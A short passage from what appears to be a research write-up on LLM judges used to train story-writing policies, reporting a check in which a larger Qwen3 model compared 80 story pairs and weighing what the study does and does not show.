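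As a check, the team had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the direct-verdict policies' stories in 42 pairs, which is consistent with no difference. Based on the gold ratings for those settings, the expected number was about 60. The study is therefore good evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can fail to predict the gold rating of the policy it trains, but weak evidence that readers would prefer the direct-verdict policies' stories.
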